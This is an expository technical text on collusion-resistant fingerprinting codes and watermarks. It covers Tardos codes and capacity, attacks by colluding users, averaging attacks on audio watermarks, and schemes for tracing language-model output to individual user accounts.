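$$m \approx 2c^2 \ln 2 \cdot \log_2 n = 2c^2\ln n,$$

because $\ln 2 \cdot \log_2 n$ is simply $\ln n$. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) cites the same work by Huang and Moulin but gives the constant as $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39, in front of a natural logarithm. That can't be right. The factor $\ln 2$ belongs with a base-2 logarithm and disappears when the logarithm is natural. The smaller constant would put the million-user example at 2,900 positions, below the 4,100 that the capacity gives.

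The capacity result contains $\ln n$ rather than $\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ because ε stays fixed as the number of users grows, so the contribution of ε becomes negligible. At a million users, however, ε still accounts for a third of the 20.7 in the example.

*Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014) reports that using q versions of each marked item instead of two shortens the best code length to $2c^2\ln n/(q-1)$. Sixteen versions would cut 4,100 positions to about 280, again in the large-coalition limit.

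### Five standard attacks

An issuer needs all these positions only against the most damaging attack. Researchers usually compare five attacks, which Laarhoven (2014) describes in a companion paper. In each attack, the coalition counts how many members have a 1 at a position and applies a fixed rule to choose its output there. If all members have the same value, the marking assumption requires them to output that value.

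| Attack | What the coalition writes where its copies differ | Chance of a 1 if two of five members have a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | The symbol of a member picked at random | 40% |
| Majority | The more common symbol | 0% |
| Minority | The rarer symbol | 100% |
| All-ones | A 1 | 100% |
| Coin flip | Either symbol with equal chance | 50% |

If the issuer knows which attack to expect, the code length it needs varies greatly from one attack to another. The next table gives the lengths that Laarhoven derives for an issuer that scores each user separately. The numbers in brackets come from applying each formula to the million-user example, with $\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ in place of $\ln n$. They are rough because the formulas hold for large coalitions.

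| Attack | Issuer knows the attack before sending out copies | Issuer learns the attack only after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | $2c^2\ln n$ (4,100) | $2c^2\ln n$ (4,100) |
| Coin flip | $8.33\,c\ln n$ (1,700) | $5.18\,c^{1.5}\ln n$ (3,400) |
| Majority | $3.14\,c\ln n$ (650) | $2.41\,c^{1.5}\ln n$ (1,600) |
| All-ones | $2.08\,c\ln n$ (430) | $1.83\,c^{1.5}\ln n$ (1,200) |
| Minority | $2.08\,c\ln n$ (430) | $0.66\,c^{1.5}\ln n$ (430) |

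The all-ones attack shows why advance knowledge helps so much. An issuer who expects it can set every bias to about $0.69/c$, so that no member of the coalition has a 1 at half of all positions. The leaked copy has a 0 at exactly those positions, and each 0 clears every user who has a 1 there. Laboratories face the same problem when they pool blood samples, since a pool tests positive if any sample in it is infected. Statisticians have studied this problem, known as group testing, since the 1940s.

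An issuer who learns of the attack only after the leak will already have drawn its biases from the arcsine distribution, which puts few of them near the most useful value. The required code length then grows as $c^{1.5}$. By these formulas, a coin flip by ten attackers requires nearly as long a code as interleaving does.

Knowing that a coalition is interleaving doesn't help the issuer trace it at all. The coalition copies each symbol from a random member, so it writes a 1 with probability equal to the bias, the same probability the issuer used to choose every user's bit. The leaked copy therefore looks like another user's codeword, and the issuer can identify the coalition only by the copy's slight resemblance to the codewords of its c members. Majority, minority and all-ones attacks are deterministic, so every leaked symbol reveals something definite about the members' bits as a group.

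Tardos's analysis could not have ranked the attacks because it relies on means and variances of scores that stay the same whatever the coalition does, as Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009) point out in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes*. They instead measure an attack's damage by the rate at which an issuer can still identify users, whatever tracing rule the issuer applies.

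### The game between issuer and coalition

Usually the issuer doesn't know the attack and the coalition doesn't know the biases. Huang and Moulin model this as a zero-sum game. The issuer chooses the distribution of the biases, and the coalition chooses the probability of writing a 1 for each possible number of members who have a 1. The payoff, which the issuer tries to maximize and the coalition tries to minimize, is the information that one leaked symbol carries about the coalition's bits, divided by c. They proved that the game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, and that the payoff there is the capacity.

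For large coalitions, the saddle point is the arcsine distribution against interleaving. A change of variables makes the reason visible. Let $g(p)$ be the chance that the coalition writes a 1 when a fraction p of its members have one. The marking assumption requires $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$. Now turn both quantities into angles by writing $p = \sin^2 r$ and $g = \sin^2 s$. Huang and Moulin's formula for the payoff at a position then reduces to

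$$\frac{1}{2c^2\ln 2}\left(\frac{ds}{dr}\right)^2.$$

The coalition chooses a path for s, which must rise from 0 to 90 degrees as r does, and the square of the path's slope counts against the coalition.

Suppose first that the issuer uses arcsine biases, meaning it draws $r$ uniformly between 0 and 90 degrees. The coalition wants to minimize the average squared slope. A constant slope of 1 does this, because with squaring, any steep stretch raises the average more than a flat stretch lowers it. A constant slope of 1 means $s = r$, so $g(p) = p$, which is the interleaving attack.

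If instead the coalition uses interleaving, the slope is 1 everywhere and every bias has the same payoff, so the issuer gains nothing by changing its distribution. But if the issuer used any distribution other than arcsine, the coalition could make the slope steep where biases are rare and gentle where they are common, which would lower the payoff below its value under arcsine biases.

Huang and Moulin also interpret the attack statistically, as an attempt to estimate the secret bias from the c bits the coalition holds. The better the estimate, the less the coalition reveals. The arcsine distribution, which Bayesian statisticians call Jeffreys' prior, makes this kind of estimate hardest. In the interleaving attack, the coalition writes a 1 with a probability equal to its best estimate of the bias. If the coalition knew the biases, the capacity would fall to $2^{-(c-1)}/c$, which for ten attackers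 is about 37 times lower than with secret biases.

The proof that interleaving is the worst attack applies to large coalitions. For small ones, Huang and Moulin solved the game numerically. When the issuer scores each user separately, the best attack they found is quite different from interleaving and varies irregularly with how many colluders have a 1. Laarhoven and de Weger note that the worst attack on a particular scheme, such as Tardos's, may also differ from the worst attack in the game as a whole. An issuer who tests a code for small coalitions only against interleaving may therefore overestimate how well it resists collusion.

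The game also leads to a better way to score. Laarhoven's score assumes that the coalition interleaves. Each position adds the logarithm of how much likelier a colluder is than an innocent user to have that bit. With arcsine biases, this score reaches the constant of 2 for large coalitions, whatever attack they use. It also needs no cut-off on the biases. With Tardos's weights, a match on a bit that one user in ten thousand has counts about 33 times as much as a match on a bit that one in ten has. With the logarithm and ten attackers, it counts about 11 times as much, so a single rare match is less likely to get an innocent user accused. The drawback is that typical scores depend on the attack, so the issuer has to rescale them after the leak before it can apply a threshold.

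### The cost of decoding

All the lengths so far assume that the issuer scores each user separately, which Huang and Moulin call simple decoding. The work is proportional to the code length times the number of users. For a million users and 4,100 positions, that is about four billion additions, which a single computer can handle.

A joint decoder scores groups of users by how well the leaked copy fits the hypothesis that the group made it. This uses evidence that simple decoding ignores, since two users' copies may each account for part of the leaked copy and together account for nearly all of it. When the issuer knows the attack in advance, joint decoding cuts the code length for the majority attack from $3.14\,c\ln n$ to $1.44\,c\ln n$, and for the coin-flip attack from $8.33\,c\ln n$ to $4.48\,c\ln n$. The lengths for all-ones and minority also fall to $1.44\,c\ln n$.

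The gain from joint decoding against interleaving shrinks toward zero as the coalition grows. Laarhoven gives the same limiting capacity for both kinds of decoding, whether or not the attack is known. Joint decoding therefore helps most against coalitions that choose a weaker attack, or against small coalitions, for which the limit is not yet accurate.

Scoring every group of k among n users takes work proportional to $n^k$. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so scoring every pair takes about half a million times as long as scoring each user individually. They form about $3 \times 10^{53}$ groups of ten.

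Searching for near matches instead of scoring every user can reduce the work. In a test by Laarhoven with three interleaving attackers, 100,000 innocent users and 5,000 positions, the search made about 5,800 comparisons instead of 100,000, which made it 17 times faster. However, it needed about twice the memory and found only about one of the three colluders on average, and none in some runs. The method also applies to joint decoding and could save more work there, but the test covered only simple decoding.

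### When the coalition is larger than planned

An issuer often can't choose the length, because the carrier has room for only so many marks. The formula for the best possible code then gives the largest coalition that the issuer can plan for:

$$c \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{2\ln(n/\varepsilon)}}.$$

With a million users, ε = 0.001 and room for 1,000 positions, the limit is about five attackers. To plan for ten, the issuer needs room for 4,000 positions.

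Nothing prevents a sixth attacker from joining. The proof of Tardos's code implies that innocent users would still be safe, but the code might fail to trace the attackers. Huang and Moulin (2009), in *Saddle-point Solution of the Fingerprinting Capacity Game Under the Marking Assumption*, draw the same conclusion for codes that reach capacity. If a decoder is allowed to name nobody, it will tend to do so when the coalition is too large, because no one's score is convincing. Huang and Moulin suggest that the issuer can still give the authorities a list of the most probable suspects as leads. This list is not an accusation, and with a million users, some of the people near the top will probably be innocent.

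Tracing fails gradually as a coalition grows past the planned size. Tardos's original constants leave a margin. If the members' scores are equal, they fall to the threshold only when the coalition is about 1.6 times the planned size, or around sixteen attackers for a code planned for ten. Most of the later reductions in code length use up this margin, and a code shortened to the constant of 2 has almost none left.

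Laarhoven and de Weger suggest that an issuer who doesn't know the coalition's size may do better drawing biases from the continuous arcsine distribution than from a short list tuned to one size, because the arcsine distribution still gives the issuer a good chance of catching a coalition slightly larger than expected.

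## When attackers can do more than the proofs allow

A coalition larger than planned still obeys the marking assumption, because it changes symbols only where its copies differ. Whether real attackers must obey it depends on a separate layer beneath the code, the method that hides each symbol in the film, text or file. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* notes that pirates can attack this layer directly, and that several copies of the same content help them estimate the hidden signal.

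Attackers can break the assumption by taking a symbol that all their copies share and either making it unreadable or changing it to a different symbol, which the issuer will take for a genuine one. If the carrier is a signal such as sound, they can also average their copies instead of picking symbols from them, so the issuer has to read a blend.

### Erased symbols

A robust fingerprinting code still traces when attackers have erased a stated fraction δ of the symbols. In the definition that Cohen and colleagues use, the coalition first builds any string y in its feasible set F(C). It may then blank up to a fraction δ of the m positions, wherever it likes:

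$$F_\delta(C) = \{\, z : z_i = y_i \text{ for some } y \in F(C), \text{ except at up to } \delta m \text{ positions where } z_i = \bot \,\}.$$

The symbol ⊥ means an unreadable mark. With 1,000 positions and δ = 0.2, the coalition may blank any 200 of them, including those where all its copies agree. The code is robust if the tracing rule still almost always accuses someone, and almost never anyone outside the coalition.

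If 20 percent of marks were lost at random, the issuer would need only 25 percent more positions to compensate. But a coalition will choose which marks to erase, and under Tardos's scoring, all of its expected score comes from positions where its members agree. With arcsine biases, ten members agree at about 35 percent of positions. If they erase all of those marks, and the issuer scores only the marks it can read, their expected total score is zero. Cohen and colleagues accordingly describe Tardos's code as not robust to adversarial erasures.

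Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery (2010), in *Robust fingerprinting codes*, built a robust code on the basis of Tardos's. Cohen and colleagues give its length as

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,(c\log c)^2 \log n}{1-\delta}\right),$$

"with very large constants". Here λ is a security parameter, and raising it makes errors rarer. The denominator is the share of marks that attackers leave readable, so the code doubles in length if the issuer plans for half the marks to disappear and becomes ten times as long if it plans for 90 percent. The issuer must choose δ before handing out any copies.

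The other factors lengthen the code more than the erasures do. The earlier example had a million users, ten attackers and an error rate of 0.001. With δ = 1/2, λ = ln 1,000, natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 101,000 positions. Tardos's formula, also with a constant of 1, gives about 2,100. The robust code is therefore nearly fifty times as long, even before its very large constant is included.

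*Making Collusion-Secure Codes (More) Robust against Bit Erasure* (Nuida, 2009) instead gives a general method for converting an ordinary fingerprinting code into a robust one. Applied to short codes that Nuida and others had designed earlier, the method gives a length of order $c^2\log^2 c$, the same dependence on the coalition's size.

### Altered symbols

An altered mark looks genuine, unlike an erased one, which leaves a visible gap. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, designed codes that tolerate altered marks. They needed these codes for a problem in privacy theory, where the "coalition" is a program that answers statistical questions about a set of personal records. The program's answers are only approximate, so it routinely breaks the marking assumption. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis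 is Hard* (2014) relaxes that assumption by requiring the coalition to respect its shared symbols at 99 percent of positions instead of all of them.

Tardos's code can't tolerate any fixed fraction of errors once coalitions are large. A coalition can ignore its copies and write the result of a coin toss at every position. The leaked string then contains no information about anyone, so no tracing rule can work. Yet the coalition has broken the marking assumption only where its members' copies agreed and the coin toss gave a different symbol. That is about 18 percent of positions for ten members and less than 6 percent for a hundred. The share keeps shrinking as the coalition grows, because larger groups agree at fewer positions.

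To make agreement common again, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan pad the code with dummy positions where every user has the same symbol and shuffle them in among the real ones. A coalition can't tell which of its shared symbols matter, so most of its alterations fall on dummies. The padding lengthens the code only by a constant factor, but their construction tolerates errors at just one position in 75.

*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* raised this to any fraction below one half, with a length still of order $c^2\log(n/\varepsilon)$ for a fixed fraction. One half is the limit for any two-symbol code, because a string of coin tosses disagrees with the shared symbols at no more than about half of all positions. A code with this tolerance also handles erasures, because the issuer can replace each unreadable mark with a coin toss, which will be wrong half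 the time.

### Averaged sound recordings

Attackers with several copies of an audio recording can average them instead of choosing between versions. The speech is the same in every copy, so averaging leaves it intact and blends the marks. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* measured the effect on five watermarking systems that use neural networks to write and read the marks. Four hide 16 bits in a recording, and the fifth, TimbreWM, hides 10.

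The researchers used 300 ten-second recordings from 100 speakers, half in Mandarin and half in English. For each recording and system, they made differently marked copies, checked that the decoder read every copy correctly, and averaged two, three, five or eight of them. They counted a trace as a failure if the decoder's output matched no member of the coalition.

| System | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies | 8 copies |
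|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 99.0% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| WavMark | 96.7% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| TimbreWM | 87.7% | 84.7% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| VoiceMark | 93.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| WMCodec | 99.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Each bit from a random member, 16 bits | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Each bit from a random member, 10 bits | 89.1% | 94.3% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

The attack barely reduced sound quality. PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality with a ceiling of about 4.6, stayed above 4 in every test. With five copies, the average tracing failure rate stayed above 96 percent even when one copy was up to 50 milliseconds out of sync, or when the researchers first compressed the copies as MP3 or Opus files.

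The last two rows give the failure rate under the interleaving attack. For two copies and 16 bits, it is 97.9 percent, almost the same as the 98 percent calculated earlier for a pair of random serial numbers. The rates are so close because the systems used no fingerprinting code, only a plain payload in which every possible bit string counted as a different user. The study therefore shows that tracing needs a fingerprinting code, not that such codes fail.

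When the researchers averaged eight copies marked with TimbreWM, the decoder in every trial returned the majority bit at each position that was not tied. A majority vote respects the marking assumption and is far from the worst attack on a good code. Tracing still failed in 92 percent of the trials because the majority string usually belonged to no one in the coalition.

The best possible code needs 4,100 positions against ten attackers among a million users. At 16 symbols per ten-second clip, those positions would take up about 43 minutes of audio.

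#### Bits that both copies share

A code would also have to cope with decoders that misread mixtures of copies. To test for this, the researchers mixed two copies in varying proportions. The copies carried payloads A and B, which differed in a single bit. If the marking assumption holds, the decoder can return only A or B. AudioSeal did so in 299 of 300 trials. VoiceMark often returned something else when the mixture was close to half and half, so bits that both copies shared must have changed.

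The likely reason is how VoiceMark stores its payload. AudioSeal's decoder gives a score for each bit, while VoiceMark's recovers a class in the network's internal representation and translates it into 16 bits. If a blend is decoded as the wrong class, several bits can be corrupted at once. An ordinary fingerprinting code looks reasonable for a system like AudioSeal, but VoiceMark would need one that tolerates errors. To choose that code, an issuer would need to know what fraction of shared bits change, which the study doesn't report.

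#### Framing an outsider

In another experiment, the attackers knew the coalition's payloads and those of possible victims, and tried to make the decoder identify a particular outsider. With eight copies, they succeeded in 92.3 percent of attempts against TimbreWM, 54.4 percent against WavMark and 43.6 percent against AudioSeal. Against VoiceMark and WMCodec, whose response to blends is harder to predict, they succeeded about 1 percent of the time. The victims in each trial were the ten outsiders the coalition could most easily imitate, so these rates don't apply to an arbitrary person. Tardos's scheme blocks this attack as long as every outsider's codeword stays secret.

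Screening copies by the decoder's confidence in its bits helped a good deal. The researchers set thresholds to keep about 95 percent of genuine single copies. With eight copies, the screen rejected every plain average from AudioSeal, WavMark and TimbreWM, 88 percent from WMCodec and 78 percent from VoiceMark. It cut successful framing to 4.4 percent or less. The screen turns false accusations into missed traces, since a rejected copy identifies nobody. The attackers in this test weren't trying to get past the screen, so a coalition that knew about it might do better.

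### How many copies defeat any scheme

Better marks can survive the averaging of many more than two copies, but not of an unlimited number. *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks* (Ergun, Kilian and Kumar, 1999) proved a limit that applies however the issuer designs the marks. The paper treats a document as a list of m numbers. The issuer may shift these numbers differently for each buyer, as long as the Euclidean distance from the original stays below a bound. The attackers' version must stay about as close to the original.

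In the proof, t attackers average their copies and add a little random noise. Suppose the detector correctly names user 1 as a member. Now swap user 1 for someone else. The average of t copies moves by at most 1/t of the largest distance between two copies, and once t is big enough, the noise hides such a small shift. The detector can't reliably tell the two coalitions apart, so it will sometimes name user 1 for a copy that user 1 had no part in. It can avoid this only by rarely naming anyone. The number of copies required is of order

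$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{\ln m}},$$

times a constant that depends on how much damage to the document the attackers will accept. Without the constant, that is 33 copies for a document with 10,000 usable numbers and 269 for one with a million.

The theorem applies to any scheme, but the false-accusation rate it guarantees is only some power of 1/m, which can be small for a long document. It rules out a detector that regularly catches coalitions of this size while keeping false accusations negligible. Ergun and colleagues regard false accusations as catastrophic because someone who misidentifies an innocent person one time in a hundred may never be able to accuse anybody credibly. They also concede that Euclidean distance isn't always a good measure of whether a copy is still worth having.

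Below the limit, good marks do work. Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues (1998), in *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks*, showed that many schemes fail against a small fixed number of copies, but that marks drawn from a normal distribution withstand up to the order of $\sqrt{m/\ln n}$ copies, where n is the number of copies in circulation. As Ergun and colleagues point out, this guarantee needs a special assumption about the documents or a restricted class of attacks. Even so, the two results nearly meet, and they have the same square-root form as the largest coalition that a fingerprinting code can handle. (Ergun and colleagues warn against comparing the two models directly, since Boneh and Shaw's attackers can't touch a shared mark at all.)

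Averaging can even help the issuer, because every member of the colluding group leaves a trace in the averaged copy. Trappe, Wu and colleagues (2003), in *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, designed codes in which every combination of up to K codewords is unique, so the issuer can identify the whole group and not just one member.

All of this applies to carriers that attackers can average number by number, such as sound, images and model weights. It does not apply to text, because two paragraphs cannot be averaged this way.

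### Removing a mark without a second copy

An attacker may not need a coalition to remove a watermark from text or images that a model generates. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark from a model's output without seriously damaging its quality.

The result starts from an observation about what attackers want. A student who has a watermarked essay doesn't need the same essay in other words. Any essay that would get the same grade will do. The assumptions are:

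- The attacker has a quality oracle, which is a way to judge whether a given output answers the prompt as well as the original does.
- The attacker has a perturbation oracle, which makes small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. Enough of these changes in a row must be able to lead from any good answer to any other, and must eventually "mix", so that the end point no longer depends on the start.

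If both hold, a long enough chain of changes ends at an effectively random good answer, chosen without any influence from the secret key. A detector that flagged most such answers would also flag most good answers by people who never used the model, so it can flag these answers only at its false-positive rate $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$. In its simplest form, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about $(1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}})/2$, or 45 percent against a detector with a 10 percent false-positive rate. The rate is halved because this version guarantees success only when the starting output is of at least median quality. Under a stronger mixing assumption, the rate approaches $1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

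Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks in 200-token continuations of news articles. Average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones, but this comparison covered only examples where the attack had removed the watermark. The attack also worked on two image watermarks.

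In tracing, this causes a missed trace. No fingerprinting code can prevent it, because tracing with a code requires readable symbols, and the length of a robust code grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Innocent users are at no greater risk of being accused, because the final text is no more related to their codewords than any unrelated text is.

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. Zhang and colleagues think these are still useful for tracing a specific text or image and for making misuse harder. For example, someone who leaks a confidential report written by an agent needs that report with its facts intact, whereas the romance scammer from the first example can use any message that charms the victim. A prompt with only one acceptable answer defeats the attack because the attacker has no other answer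 to switch to, but for the same reason the answer can't carry a watermark.

Francati, Goonatilake and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* whether every cryptographic watermark still faces some barrier. For marks made of two symbols, there is already one, by the coin-toss argument: attackers who can rewrite half of the hidden bits can leave no signal.

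Other researchers have disputed how much the impossibility result matters. Cohen and colleagues accept that it applies to motivated attackers with resources, but argue that a little extra overhead can make a bad actor's job significantly harder. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions.

They checked mixing by taking two answers to the same prompt, altering one up to a thousand times, and asking a language model which answer the altered text came from. If the changes had mixed, the model would have been right half the time, but it was right in 98.8 percent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. To check the quality assumption, they compared automatic judges with human ones on 795 altered texts. The best automatic judge had an F1 score of 77 percent. In full attacks on three text watermarks, removal succeeded 26 percent of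 the time on average, and only 10.5 percent of the time after human reviewers threw out texts whose quality had dropped.

The mixing test proves less than it seems to, because a text can lose its watermark and still be recognisable from the topic and structure it shares with its original. Mixing is enough to remove a watermark but not necessary, as the 26 percent shows. The quality figures are stronger evidence because they measure what attackers achieved, but they depend on the judges. The best judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the full attacks relied on a smaller model that agreed with people less often. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved. An issuer that relies on the 10.5 percent is assuming that attackers will keep using judges that weak.

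## Markers in the text an agent writes

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark makes that draw depend on a secret key.

The simplest kind uses a green list. At each step, the system uses the key and the preceding words to pick a random part of the vocabulary, and makes those "green" tokens more likely. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a quarter of the vocabulary green. They multiplied the odds of choosing a green token by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If green tokens would otherwise have had a quarter of the probability, this raises their share to 71 percent. The measured share was 62 percent,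 probably because at many steps one token is so likely that the bias makes little difference.

To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the green list for each step and counts the green tokens. A passage of 28 tokens should contain about 17 green tokens if the marked model wrote it, and about 7 otherwise. That gap is more than four standard deviations, and the detector caught practically every marked text at this length.

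Unlike a green list, a distortion-free watermark does not change how often the model uses each word. In one version, the key supplies a random number between 0 and 1 for each step. The system lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token where the number falls, so each token still comes up as often as its probability requires. Someone with the key can repeat the process and check whether it gives the same text. An undetectable watermark meets a stricter standard, under which no efficient test can tell marked from unmarked output without the key, even after many queries.

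All of these methods work only when the model has a choice of what to write. Cohen and colleagues give the example of reciting the Gettysburg Address, where only one text is correct, so it can't carry a mark. This freedom to choose is usually measured by entropy, which is high when many continuations are plausible and zero when only one is.

### From detection to a name

A zero-bit watermark shows only that the marked model wrote a text. To trace the text, the vendor also has to find out which account the model wrote it for.

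The vendor could give every account its own key, which would work well against some coalitions. If several users paste their texts together, each passage still carries its own user's mark, so the vendor could name everyone who contributed a long enough passage. Cohen and colleagues reject the idea because it is slow. The vendor would have to run the detector for every account just to learn whether a text is machine-made, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users when they wrote. Each test would also have to be very strict to keep false matches rare across so many accounts.

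Their own scheme needs two keys for each position of a fingerprinting code, regardless of how many users share the code. For a million users and ten attackers, the robust code from the earlier example has about 101,000 positions if its unknown constant is 1, so the vendor would need about 202,000 keys. For a billion users, the vendor would need about 303,000 keys.

### A codeword spread over blocks

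The vendor first generates a robust fingerprinting code, which still allows tracing after attackers have erased some symbols. It assigns each user a codeword of L bits. For each position, it creates one watermark key for bit 0 and another for bit 1. A user's codeword determines which L of these 2L keys will mark that user's text.

The system then writes in blocks, each just long enough to contain the entropy that a detectable mark needs. For each block it picks a position at random, looks up the user's bit there, and watermarks the block with the matching key. Here is a user whose codeword is 0110:

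| Block | Position drawn | User's bit there | Key used for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Position 3, bit 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Position 1, bit 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Position 3, bit 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Position 2, bit 1 |

To extract the codeword from a suspect text, the vendor runs the detector with all 2L keys. If it finds the key for a 0 at some position, it reads a 0 there. If it finds only the key for a 1, it reads a 1. If it finds neither, it records a gap. The four blocks above give 011⊥, since no block has yet covered position 4. The vendor then passes the extracted word to the tracing rule of the fingerprinting code.

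The blocks can appear in any order, with other writing between them, because the key that marks a block also identifies its position in the codeword. Two users' codewords can therefore be compared even if the users asked completely different questions.

Suppose this user colludes with another whose codeword is 0011. Their bits differ at position 2, so their joint text may contain blocks for both. They both have a 0 at position 1, so neither has received text marked with the key for a 1 there, and a detector using that key will almost never respond to what they write. They can erase a bit they share, but they can't change it to the other value.

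This is the marking assumption with erasures. For film and sound, it holds only if the marks resist tampering well enough, and in some audio systems they did not. Cohen and colleagues instead prove the assumption from the watermark's low rate of false detections.

A position where both keys respond is also informative, because this should almost never happen with a single user. The published scheme records a 0 there. Cohen and colleagues point out that keeping both readings could identify more members of the coalition, but the only method they give tries every combination of readings, which takes exponential time.

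### How many blocks must survive

Each surviving block lands on one random position, and many land on positions already filled. Filling all L positions takes about $L(\ln L + \lambda)$ blocks, where λ is the security parameter and $e^{-\lambda}$ is the chance of leaving some position empty. Filling half of them takes only about $0.7L$ blocks when L is large. With a robust code, the vendor can stop there and treat the empty positions as erased.

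The theorem says that the vendor can trace a text to a member of the coalition, with a negligible chance of error, once the number of surviving blocks reaches

$$k = O\!\left(c^2 \log^2 c \cdot \log n \cdot \lambda\right)$$

for n users and at most c attackers. The blocks may come from any of the answers that the attackers received, and k does not depend on how many answers that was.

In the example with a million users and ten attackers, this comes to about 71,000 blocks if the constant is 1. Cohen and colleagues describe the real constants as very large. Even 71,000 blocks of 20 tokens each would be 1.4 million tokens, or around a million English words. A busy agent could write that much, but a leaked report would be far shorter.

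The robust code is longer than an ordinary Tardos code but can need fewer blocks, because the Tardos code has to fill every position. Cohen and colleagues assume that the Tardos code's length is proportional to $c^2 \ln n \cdot \lambda$, a looser formula than the one that gave 2,100 positions earlier. With a constant of 1, their formula gives about 9,500 positions in this example, and filling them all would take about 153,000 blocks. The gap widens as λ grows, although with the real constants the Tardos code could need fewer blocks for a particular service.

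Detection needs far less text. A single surviving block is enough to show that the model wrote part of a document, however many people colluded. With one key per account, a single block would also identify its user if it contained enough entropy to rule out all the others. The fingerprinting code therefore saves computation but requires a much longer text.

### What the theorem assumes

The underlying watermark has to be undetectable. Otherwise, attackers might be able to tell which blocks share a key and influence which positions survive. In the worst case, every surviving block belongs to one position and the vendor recovers a single bit. A second theorem by Cohen and colleagues drops the undetectability requirement, but it requires nearly all the text that the attackers ever received from the model to survive. It also assumes that the watermark still works when users build on the model's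 earlier answers. They know of no watermark that does this without being undetectable, so even this weaker result may not cover green lists. They suspect that their scheme would do better in practice, but they have not proved it.

The text must also contain enough entropy to form blocks. Much of what an agent writes is predictable, such as a tool call in a fixed format or a passage copied from a document, and may contain no blocks. This is one reason to consider embedding the marker in the agent's choice of actions instead.

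The guarantee covers coalitions of at most c users, and only if the attackers have limited computing power.

The underlying watermark determines which blocks count as surviving. Cohen and colleagues prove that an undetectable watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir is suitable. With that watermark, a block survives only if the attackers copy it word for word, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who rewords every block. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that two newer watermarks, which tolerate some edits, would also work.

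Earlier proofs covered only one answer to one prompt that the user had fixed in advance. Real users read an answer and then ask for changes, which Cohen and colleagues call adaptive prompting. They show with a contrived example that a watermark can meet the earlier standard and still fail under adaptive prompting. Any good watermark can be changed so that it switches off whenever the prompt already contains a mark. The first answer is still marked, so the changed watermark meets the earlier standard, but a user who pastes that answer back in gets unmarked text. An agent's software ordinarily does the same thing, feeding the model's earlier output back to it at every step.

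### The least text that can name one user

Li and colleagues asked how much text it takes to name a user if nobody colludes and nobody edits. In July 2026 they answered this for distortion-free watermarks with a separate random key for each of N users:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{h}$$

Here n is the number of tokens, δ is the chance of accusing any innocent user, and h is the entropy rate, the average entropy per token in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a fixed δ, the first term dominates as N grows, so the number of tokens needed is essentially $\log N/h$.

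No method can do much better, because singling out one of N users takes $\ln N$ nats of information, and a distortion-free mark can only use the randomness already in the text, which is h nats per token.

The method that reaches this limit checks which users' keys would have produced exactly the suspect text. An innocent user's key produces one particular text, which matches the suspect text with probability p, the probability the model gives to that text. The vendor accuses a matching user only if p is below δ/N, so each innocent user has at most a δ/N chance of being accused, whatever the text's length. The probability of a text the model actually generated shrinks roughly as $e^{-hn}$, so it falls below δ/N at about the length in the formula.

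For a billion users and h = 1, $\ln N$ is 20.7, so the first term comes to about 21 tokens, or one sentence. Allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation adds 7 more, for a total of 28. Li and colleagues measured entropy rates between 2.3 and 3.8 nats per token in three small models, which would shorten these lengths. Predictable text requires more tokens, and at h = 0.1 the same trace would take about 280.

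Accepting any matching key, a more obvious rule, takes about 1.6 times as much text on all three models because the text must be long enough that no innocent key is likely to match. The extra text is unnecessary because the chance that a particular innocent user's key matches can become small long before the expected number of matches among all users does.

#### Recognisable but untraceable

The length needed to name a user grows with the number of users, and the length needed to detect a mark does not. Li and colleagues prove that this leaves a range of lengths at which a text is recognisably machine-made but no method can reliably name its user. This proof is about watermarks that shift word frequencies, as green lists do. If the watermark may change each token's distribution by at most Δ nats (measured by relative entropy), then any tracing rule errs with probability

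$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{n\Delta + \ln 2}{\ln N}.$$

With a billion users and Δ = 0.1, any rule for tracing a 100-token text to an account gives the wrong account at least 48 percent of the time. Detection takes on the order of 1/Δ tokens, regardless of the number of users.

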